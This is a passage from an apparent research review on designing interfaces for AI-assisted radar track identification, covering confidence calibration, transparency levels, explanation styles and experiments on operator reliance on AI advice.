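The table is more useful than the summary, because the worst gap here is in the group that operators are least likely to check. The team also needs enough cases to measure accuracy precisely. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 cases will usually give a figure between 84 and 96 per cent, and a sample of 1,000 will give one between 88 and 92. The team should repeat the check for each kind of case, because a group marked 90 per cent could include airliners that the classifier identifies correctly 98 per cent of the time and drones that it gets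 right only 70 per cent of the time.

If the confidence figures are too high throughout, the team can correct them without retraining the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions two methods. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, which lowers overconfident figures without changing the order of the labels. Conformal methods replace the single answer with a set, such as "airliner or tanker", built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Both methods depend on the held-out data resembling the cases in service. The paper cites evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the data change, so the figures need checking again after a change of radar or theatre.

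Confidence figures must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that marked every track 75 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on an even mix of large aircraft and drones, but would not help the analyst decide which tracks to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well language models' confidence separates right from wrong answers on factual questions. A randomly chosen right answer typically has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 70 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With separation that weak, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5 per cent.

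### Confidence figures and hedges from language models

Users can ask a language model how sure it is, but the number it gives is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it is usually too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. On average, the model put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7 per cent, but it resolved 10.3 per cent of them. Its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve, so they had some value for ranking problems but very little as probabilities.

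Open conjectures are an extreme test, but models can also be overconfident on questions with known answers. An audit of AI agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence between 90 and 100, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence did not help predict whether the model had correctly picked out the answer written by a seventeen-year-old. It cites research that traces the overconfidence to a late stage of training, in which models are optimised for reward.

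Small models, which an organisation might run on its own secure network, can be much worse calibrated. Those tested in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) scored between 16 and 29 per cent on hard ten-choice questions, and their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The probabilities the models assigned to the words they generated were also too high, but the gap was 25 to 60 points smaller. A team with access to those probabilities should therefore test them as an alternative to asking the model how sure it is, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

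Simple puzzles can reveal whether a model expresses doubt when it should. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes one in which a stamp is hidden in one of three cases, and the model must rate from 1 to 5 how confident it is about whether the stamp is in the yellow one. The model should be certain if it learns that the other two cases are empty, but not if it learns only that one of them is. A design team could write similar pairs of puzzles from its own work, one with the report that settles a track's identity and one without it.

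Hedging phrases are useful only if the model uses them at the right moments and the reader understands them as intended. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that language models hedge too little and use hedging words inconsistently. People also differ widely over what "very confident" means. One remedy is a fixed vocabulary. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a lexicon that gives each hedging phrase a range of confidence scores, derived from repeated ratings. A design team could do the same on a smaller scale by having its own operators assign a confidence score to each of ten phrases and keeping the few on which they agree. The software could then choose among those phrases according to a tested confidence score.

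### What operators do with the display

The early evidence for showing a system's confidence as it changes comes from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its confidence update continually, and had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The result is more convincing because the participants were experts and the outcome was stalls rather than ratings of trust. According to Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, the display showed both current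 confidence and its history, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped.

Taylor describes a later display for a virtual-reality dogfight in which the software flies and the pilot can take over. It showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, and the estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds. Pilots found the first indicator useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute and would have been useful only if it was reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow it.

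Experiments since 2025 have given more mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, displaying low confidence reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer. These effects are desirable if the AI really was more likely to be wrong in those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often but decided no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Similarly, an analyst who also cannot identify small drones gains little from learning that the classifier is unsure about one.

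In the largest of the recent experiments, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), source icons with or without hedged wording, or nothing. High confidence raised ratings of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The effect is small for the difference between 85 and 30 per cent, although the participants had nothing at stake and saw only one answer each.

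Their interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a sign that the AI had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error. A display could avoid this by stating the meaning in the label, for example "right in about 85 of 100 similar cases".

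More detail about uncertainty can make things worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the other groups saw uncertainty marked for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or as shading on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link to check | Final answer right |
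|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marks on words increased agreement with the AI, and marks on steps sharply reduced checking, perhaps because the diagram of the reasoning seemed like a check in itself. The researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which were often overconfident, so the experiment is a fair test of displaying raw figures but not calibrated ones.

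Hedges can make people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research in which hedging reduced people's confidence and how often they accepted the AI's answers, but did not improve accuracy. If hedges miss some of the errors, people may also treat the absence of a hedge as reassurance, much as analysts rely on an alarm's silence.

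Showing uncertainty can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI showed high certainty. Nurse-scheduling experts in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) were less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly help. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. A team that judges a display by how confident operators feel may therefore reject one that shows uncertainty accurately.

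People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated confidence figure if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55 per cent correct in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a likely error, 44 per cent of people never learned to read it correctly. The researchers had made the confidence figures unusually informative, and few operators find out within seconds whether an AI was right. Training could supply that feedback by replaying past cases with known outcomes.

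A team can tell from its logs whether operators use the confidence figures. If operators accept cases marked 60 per cent as often as cases marked 95 per cent, the figures aren't affecting their decisions. If almost every case is marked between 90 and 100 per cent, the figures are too similar to help operators decide which cases to accept.

### The West Point experiment

Sometimes the only available sign of a system's reliability is how much it has been tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied how people respond to that information. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, choosing people aged 25 or under who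 had attended university to match the cadets.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person made ten identifications under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A label described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves.

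| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The denominators of these percentages include trials with right advice as well as trials with wrong advice, so 3.9 per cent is not the share of wrong advice that cadets followed. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice (870 across both groups), their model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

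The rejection figures are harder to interpret, because anyone who did not switch after correct advice was counted as rejecting it. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they include rounds where the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's. If so, the table would count a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and changed nothing as rejecting correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases, and their likely inclusion here makes the 44.4 per cent rejection rate weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

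The experiment also cannot prove that military training caused the difference between the groups, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested the two groups three years apart, and AI tools spread widely in between. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, but they could not adjust for the year.

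The more useful finding for interface design is that cadets changed their answers more often with the well-tested label (8.5 per cent of trials) than with the in-testing label (4.6 per cent). Each label appeared in about 1,040 cadet trials, and the rates pool AI and human advisers. For civilians, the label made almost no difference (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The gap between the cadets' rates is more dependable than the rates, because the paper's summary statistics give cadets an overall switching rate of 14 per cent, about twice as high.

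The cadets deferred more to the adviser because it was labelled well-tested, although it was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. An organisation that labels a system "tested" should expect its officers to defer to it more too, so it should first test the system in the conditions they will face.

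### When a check is worth making

One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself". That is probably the best use for it, and simple arithmetic can guide the decision. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of acting on an error > cost of the check

Suppose that acting on an error causes 200 minutes of rework, and that a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors.

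| Real accuracy | Expected saving from a check | Worth 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 × 0.80 × 200 = 3.2 minutes | No |
| 95% | 0.05 × 0.80 × 200 = 8 minutes | Yes |
| 90% | 0.10 × 0.80 × 200 = 16 minutes | Yes |

The check breaks even at an accuracy of about 96.9 per cent. Suppose the system is right in only 90 per cent of the cases it shows as 98 per cent. An operator who correctly applies the rule to that wrong figure will skip a 5-minute check that would have saved 16 minutes on average, a net loss of 11 minutes per case. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, the skipped check would have saved nearly 29 minutes on average.

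The rule assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and that the harm from an error can be measured in minutes. No number of minutes sensibly represents the harm of mistaking an airliner for a military aircraft, and with any very large number, the rule would require a check at every accuracy a classifier is likely to reach. An analyst with one minute per track cannot spend five minutes checking each one, however useful the checks would be, so the figures are useful mainly for deciding which tracks to check.

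A display can do this arithmetic for the operator and show "check this one" whenever accuracy falls below the break-even point. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends turning confidence into suggestions that people can act on, and such a cue also avoids confusion over what a percentage means. However, someone has to keep the threshold up to date. If the time lost to an error doubles to 400 minutes, the break-even accuracy rises to 98.4 per cent, and a cue still set at 96.9 per cent will lead operators to skip checks they should make.

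## Showing the system's reasons and evidence

A cue such as "check this one" directs an analyst to a doubtful track, but the analyst still needs information to check its label against. Designers can display at least five kinds.

| What the display shows | Example for the label "civil airliner" | What the operator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Speed, height and course from radar | Whether the label fits the track |
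| Features that drove the result | "Mostly height and steady course" | Whether the software relied on sensible cues |
| What would have changed it | "Would be 'military' if 60 knots faster" | How close the case was to another label |
| Goal and forecast | "Should begin its descent in ten minutes" | Whether the aircraft does what the software expects |
| Written account | "The track follows a commercial route at a normal cruising height" | Whatever the text happens to mention |

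The features that drove a classification and the alternative label help explain the classifier's output, but an analyst needs the source data for information about the aircraft itself. An analyst who learns that the classifier chose "airliner" because of the aircraft's height and steady course still has to judge whether a military transport could fly the same way.

Software identifies the features behind a classification by estimating how much each input changed the score, and the estimate can be wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The researchers replaced the features that the explanation ranked highest with other realistic values, then measured how far the probability of the original label fell. Suppose a classifier gives "airliner" 90 per cent and the explanation names height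 and course as the main reasons. If swapping in heights and courses from other tracks cuts the probability to 50 per cent, those features mattered. If it falls only to 88 per cent, the explanation is misleading and operators shouldn't see it.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed a result. To find one, the software searches for a small change in the inputs that produces a different label. The search has to stay within possible values, or it will propose changes that no aircraft could make.

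A written account of a system's reasons usually comes from a language model. The model may be summarising a computed explanation or producing plausible reasons for an answer reached in some other way, and the two look the same on a screen. The wording also matters. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which inform the operator's own decision, from prescriptive ones, which steer the operator towards a particular choice. For example, "This track left its filed route two minutes ago" is descriptive, while "Treat this track as military because it left its route" is prescriptive.

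### Three levels of transparency

Most military research on this subject uses the word transparency for how well an interface lets an operator understand what a system intends, why, and what it expects to happen. The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided the information into three levels. Suppose that software proposes sending a drone to search a harbour:

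- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals and proposed action: "Send drone 2 to the harbour."
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "Drone 1 is closer but short of fuel."
- Level 3 is its forecast, with the uncertainty: "Arrives in 12 minutes, with an 80 per cent chance of finishing the search before dark."

Chen and colleagues' levels follow a standard theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands them, then projects what will happen next. Each level in that theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues' levels can be shown separately, so an operator with little time might see only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

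Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, because trust in a system should fall if the display reveals that it is unreliable. They expected more information to increase workload because the operator has more to read, although software can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator.

### Experiments with drones and ship tracks

Showing operators a system's reasons and evidence has often not increased their workload, contrary to expectations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles using software that recommended a first and a second plan. The first plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, but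 workload and response time did not.

Later experiments at the University of Western Australia show where the improvement comes from. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, adjusted for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time.

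With low transparency, students saw how much weight the software gave to each of the three criteria. With high transparency, they also saw bar charts of its calculations, with an icon for each condition included. When the software failed to account for rain, the rain icon appeared on the map but not on the chart, so an attentive student could catch the error.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
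|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With advice that is right 75 per cent of the time, these rates give an overall accuracy of 82.5 per cent for low transparency (0.75 × 86 + 0.25 × 72) and 86.5 per cent for high. The students had scored about 83 per cent and taken about 14 seconds in practice missions without advice. The less transparent system saved them time but hardly improved their choices. With the more transparent one, they did slightly better than either they or the software did alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the advice, because the students did the unaided missions first, when they had the least experience.

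Nearly all of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. The same pattern held when *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. High transparency made people faster, lowered their workload and helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice overall. But it also made them more inclined to agree, and it did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice.

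The same paper reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, that tested whether people use the extra detail better when they ask for it themselves. The students requested it on about 41 per cent of missions and were no more accurate than when the experimenters chose for them. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they thought difficult, but not significantly more often on missions with a larger penalty for error. A button marked "show reasons" may therefore go unused when a mistake would do the most harm.

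Partial explanations can take more effort to use than complete ones. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students either no extra information, the software's final scores for each vehicle, or those scores with the conditions and amounts behind them. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. Workload was 51.3, 59.3 and 52.9 out of 100, respectively. People who see only the final scores have to work out how the software reached them.

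The format probably matters as well. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment on a similar task, also found faster decisions and lower workload with more transparency. It attributes both results to using icons and graphics where earlier studies had used text. Even concise explanations accumulate when many things happen at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire covering six aspects of workload, with the physical one left out. Median scores were 66.0 and 72.5 in the two quieter scenarios and 86.0 and 84.5 in the two where several events occurred together. The number of events rose along with the number of explanations, so the study can't show how much of the increase the explanations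 caused.

Results for identifying ships and tracks are more mixed. In *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification*, a student thesis, software identified tracks correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its errors came from lacking information such as the ship's own radar data. More transparency made participants better at telling right identifications from wrong ones, but also more willing to accept both. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people watched a display like a naval radar screen for ships behaving suspiciously. Software that highlighted ships helped them, but showing the reason for each highlight did not help further.

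Operators can sometimes tell from the source image when to doubt the software. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students classified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The automated advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. As the title indicates, communicating useful information about the advice helped the students calibrate their trust, but superficial human likeness did not.

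Reviews generally support transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) examined 17 experiments, about half of them military. It found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised a system. A meta-analysis cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but it also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation.

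### A dashboard and a conversation with the same evidence

Language models can now answer an operator's questions about an alert. Nguyen and colleagues compared a conversational interface of this kind with a conventional dashboard for their system, which detects cyberattacks on drones by combining network traffic with flight data. The dashboard showed how each input generally affected the result, which features drove a particular result and what changes would have altered it. It also let users try out other values. In the conversational version, a language model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters) selected which of these explanations a question needed, ran it and summarised the output in prose.

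The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning, though the paper does not describe them as drone operators. The researchers divided them evenly among the dashboard, the conversation and a control group that saw only the system's verdict. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, chosen so that the AI was right on 14 and wrong on six. The researchers included some wrong verdicts with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, so that participants could not identify the errors from the confidence figures.

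| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Decision accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the control group. But the AI alone was right on 14 of 20 alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70 per cent. The control group scored less than that, the conversational interface group scored one percentage point more, and the dashboard group scored four points more.

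The published averages also allow a rough count of how many wrong verdicts each group accepted. If participants simply accepted or rejected each verdict, then:

wrong verdicts accepted = (verdicts accepted − correct decisions + 6) ÷ 2

The control group accepted 14.8 verdicts on average (0.74 × 20) and made 12.4 correct decisions, so it must have accepted 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts. The same calculation gives 4.2 for the dashboard group and 4.8 for the conversation group. Acceptance of right verdicts rose from 10.6 out of 14 in the control group to about 13 in each of the other two. By this calculation, explanations improved accuracy only because people accepted more right verdicts, much as in the vehicle experiments, and did not help people reject wrong ones. The fall in RSR does not contradict this, because RSR covers only the alerts on which a person's first answer was right, and the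 groups may have differed in their first answers.

Users' ratings of the two interfaces were a poor guide to their behaviour. Average trust was 4.23 for the conversational interface and 4.20 for the dashboard. The conversational interface scored somewhat higher for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and slightly higher for understanding (3.78 against 3.68), yet its users were the most likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that coherent prose made the AI's advice easier to accept and its uncertainty harder to notice, while the dashboard's raw readings encouraged users to inspect them.

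That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to settle it. With 19 people per group, and at most six alerts per person contributing to RSR, the differences between dashboard and conversation could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested for a difference across all three groups, not between those two. Their test statistics for reliance are also much larger than expected from 57 people with such scattered scores, perhaps because the tests counted several observations per person. The statistic for accuracy is about the expected size. The study gives a team choosing between a chatbot and a dashboard a reason to measure RSR with its own operators, but the team should not expect the ratio of 0.29 to 0.11 to hold.

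### Explanation styles for security analysts

Analysts in a company's security centre sort through alerts in much the same way. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 alerts, four with each style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Confidence displays used bars and shading. Prose explanations went from observation to reasoning to conclusion in two or three sentences. Counterfactuals were statements such as "If the source address were not on a threat list, this alert would have lower priority", with sliders for some values. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and let people open the written reasons beneath it.

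| | Confidence | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Prose explanations were the fastest to use, but some novices accepted them uncritically, which fits the pattern in the drone study. Counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions but took more effort. One senior analyst said that confidence gave the what and rationales the why, while counterfactuals "tell me how much I should care". Decisions made with the hybrid were 11 percentage points more accurate than those made with prose, and took 2.4 seconds longer per alert. Over 200 alerts, that would mean about 22 more correct decisions for eight extra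 minutes of work, which most security centres would accept.

The figures are too weak to support that claim. Each person saw only four alerts per style, so one alert moves a person's score by 25 points. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can rank the four styles but can't show whether any of them helped. It also doesn't report the AI's own accuracy, so the results can't be compared with the AI's alone, the comparison that made the drone results look so modest. Rajhans measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, whether or not the system deserved it. The share of changed decisions counts changes for the better and for the worse together. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

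### Whether explanations reveal errors or persuade

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect an operator's judgement. Some think explanations let people find errors. For example, an operator can reject a plan if the explanation shows that the software didn't account for rain, which the plan alone would not show. Chen and colleagues' model is based on this reasoning. The vehicle experiments support it, because people got better overall at telling right advice from wrong.

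The other view is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025) and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions or reducing automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues partly fits this view, since highlighting words made people somewhat more likely to adopt right advice but no better at resisting wrong advice.

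Persuasion can still pay when the AI is usually right. Suppose that a display raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the display helps whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If accepting a wrong label does nine times the harm of rejecting a right one, the display helps only when the AI is right more than 90 per cent of the time. In general:

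required accuracy = harm ratio ÷ (harm ratio + 1) = 9/10

This may explain why accuracy rose in some experiments and fell in others, so that both camps have evidence to cite. It also means that a display that improved results in a trial could later make them worse, even if the interface stays the same, when a change of radar or theatre lowers the AI's accuracy.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to reconcile the two views. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if checking the answer with it takes less effort than working it out again. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They accepted wrong answers more or less often depending on how hard the maze was, how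 hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

The time each check takes limits how many errors an analyst can catch. Suppose an analyst has ten minutes an hour to spare for checking labels, 5 per cent of which are wrong. Reclassifying a track from scratch takes 60 seconds and catches 90 per cent of errors, so the analyst can check only ten tracks an hour this way.

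| Method | Tracks in ten minutes | Share of errors caught | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify again from scratch | 10 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Compare the label with source data (15 seconds) | 40 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Read a fluent account (15 seconds) | 40 | 10% | 0.20 |

The quick comparison misses more errors per track than the thorough method, but it finds more in total because the operator can check more tracks in the same time. Reading a fluent account is just as quick, but it finds fewer errors than starting again because a good account of a wrong answer rarely includes the fact that would refute it. If a 60-second check catches 90 per cent of errors, a 15-second check must catch at least 22.5 per cent (90 × 15/60) to find as many in the same total time.

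A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone who can follow a path to the exit can confirm the answer. Few explanations of a radar track allow such a check. "Its height and speed are typical of an airliner" may also be true of a military transport, so an analyst who confirms both facts still hasn't confirmed that the aircraft is an airliner. The same difficulty is a likely reason for the poor results in the drone intrusion study, since deciding whether a chart of network features supports a verdict of "attack" takes much the same expertise as diagnosing the attack.

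The Australian experiments pose a harder problem for the proposal. Spotting a missing rain icon was surely easier than comparing two vehicles from scratch, and students with the transparent display decided faster than they had without advice, but they still accepted 27 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues, however, asked their participants after every mission whether the software's information had been accurate, and those who also received recommendations answered correctly 93 per cent of the time. Answering "accurate" every time would have been correct only about two-thirds of the time. Their participants had 60 seconds per mission instead of 25, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people can find such errors when the task requires them to look.

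Explanations therefore seem to expose errors only when checking is easy, but ease alone does not seem to make people check. General encouragement to check does little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the interface told people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully, but their accuracy did not improve. Removing the recommendation is not clearly better. Gegoff and colleagues found that without one, people judged the information slightly more accurately (94 per cent against 93) but chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent against 89). The next section covers requiring a specific check, which Nguyen and colleagues favour.

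### Redesigning an alert panel

Consider a panel that appears when the analyst clicks on a track:

> **Civil airliner.** The transponder code and filed route are consistent with commercial traffic. Updated 2 seconds ago.

It is short and easy to read, and it gives the analyst nothing to check. The text mentions only evidence that supports the label. The time stamp belongs to the newest reading, although other data behind the label may be hours old. A redesigned panel could keep the label and put the evidence beside it:

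| **Civil airliner** | Reading | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For** | Transponder code belongs to an airliner | Aircraft's own signal | 4 seconds |
| **For** | Code matches a filed flight plan | Civil aviation feed | 3 hours |
| **Against** | Descending, with no airport within 80 nautical miles | Radar; airport map | 2 seconds; 3 weeks |
| **Against** | 12 nautical miles off the filed route | Radar; civil aviation feed | 2 seconds; 3 hours |
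| **Missing** | No reply to radio call | Radio log | 1 minute |

The contrary evidence has the same space and type size as the supporting evidence. The analyst can see it without pressing a button, which matters because people in the vehicle experiments requested more detail on fewer than half of their missions. Rajhans similarly recommends displaying counter-evidence and known blind spots, such as a type of device that was absent from the training data. The row for missing information addresses a weakness in the vehicle displays, which showed an overlooked condition only by leaving out an icon. People are more likely to notice a line that reads "no reply" than an empty space.

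Naming the sources also shows how much the evidence overlaps. The two readings in favour both depend on the transponder code, because the software used it to match the flight plan. If the aircraft is transmitting a false code, both are wrong. The radar readings don't depend on the code, so the descent deserves more weight than a count of two against two would give it.

Some data goes out of date faster than other data. An airport map from three weeks ago is almost certainly still right, but a 30-second-old aircraft position is wrong if the aircraft is flying at 450 knots, because it moves 3.75 nautical miles in that time (450 ÷ 3,600 × 30). For positions, the panel could draw a circle on the map showing how far the aircraft might have moved, so the analyst doesn't have to work it out. For data that changes more slowly, such as how a building is used, the date someone last confirmed the information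 matters more than the date someone last copied the record into the system. A later section examines a real strike in which outdated data may have played a part.

Giving equal space to evidence for and against a label is risky because most tracks labelled as airliners are airliners. If the software fills the "against" rows with trivia on every track, analysts will learn to skip them. The design team can set a rule for what counts as contrary evidence, based on readings that separated right labels from wrong ones in past cases, and have the panel show "none found in 6 checks" when nothing qualifies. The team can then check the logs to see whether the panel is working. If analysts accept labels as often when there is serious contrary evidence as when there is none, they aren't using the panel. If nearly every track has contrary evidence, the rule is too loose.

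## Asking the operator to check or approve

An analyst can accept a label without reading the evidence beside it. To prevent this, a design team can make the software wait until the analyst gives their own answer, names a reason, calls a colleague over or presses "approve". This step adds time to every case, including the many in which the software is right, so it has to catch enough errors to justify the delay.

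### Making people think before they accept

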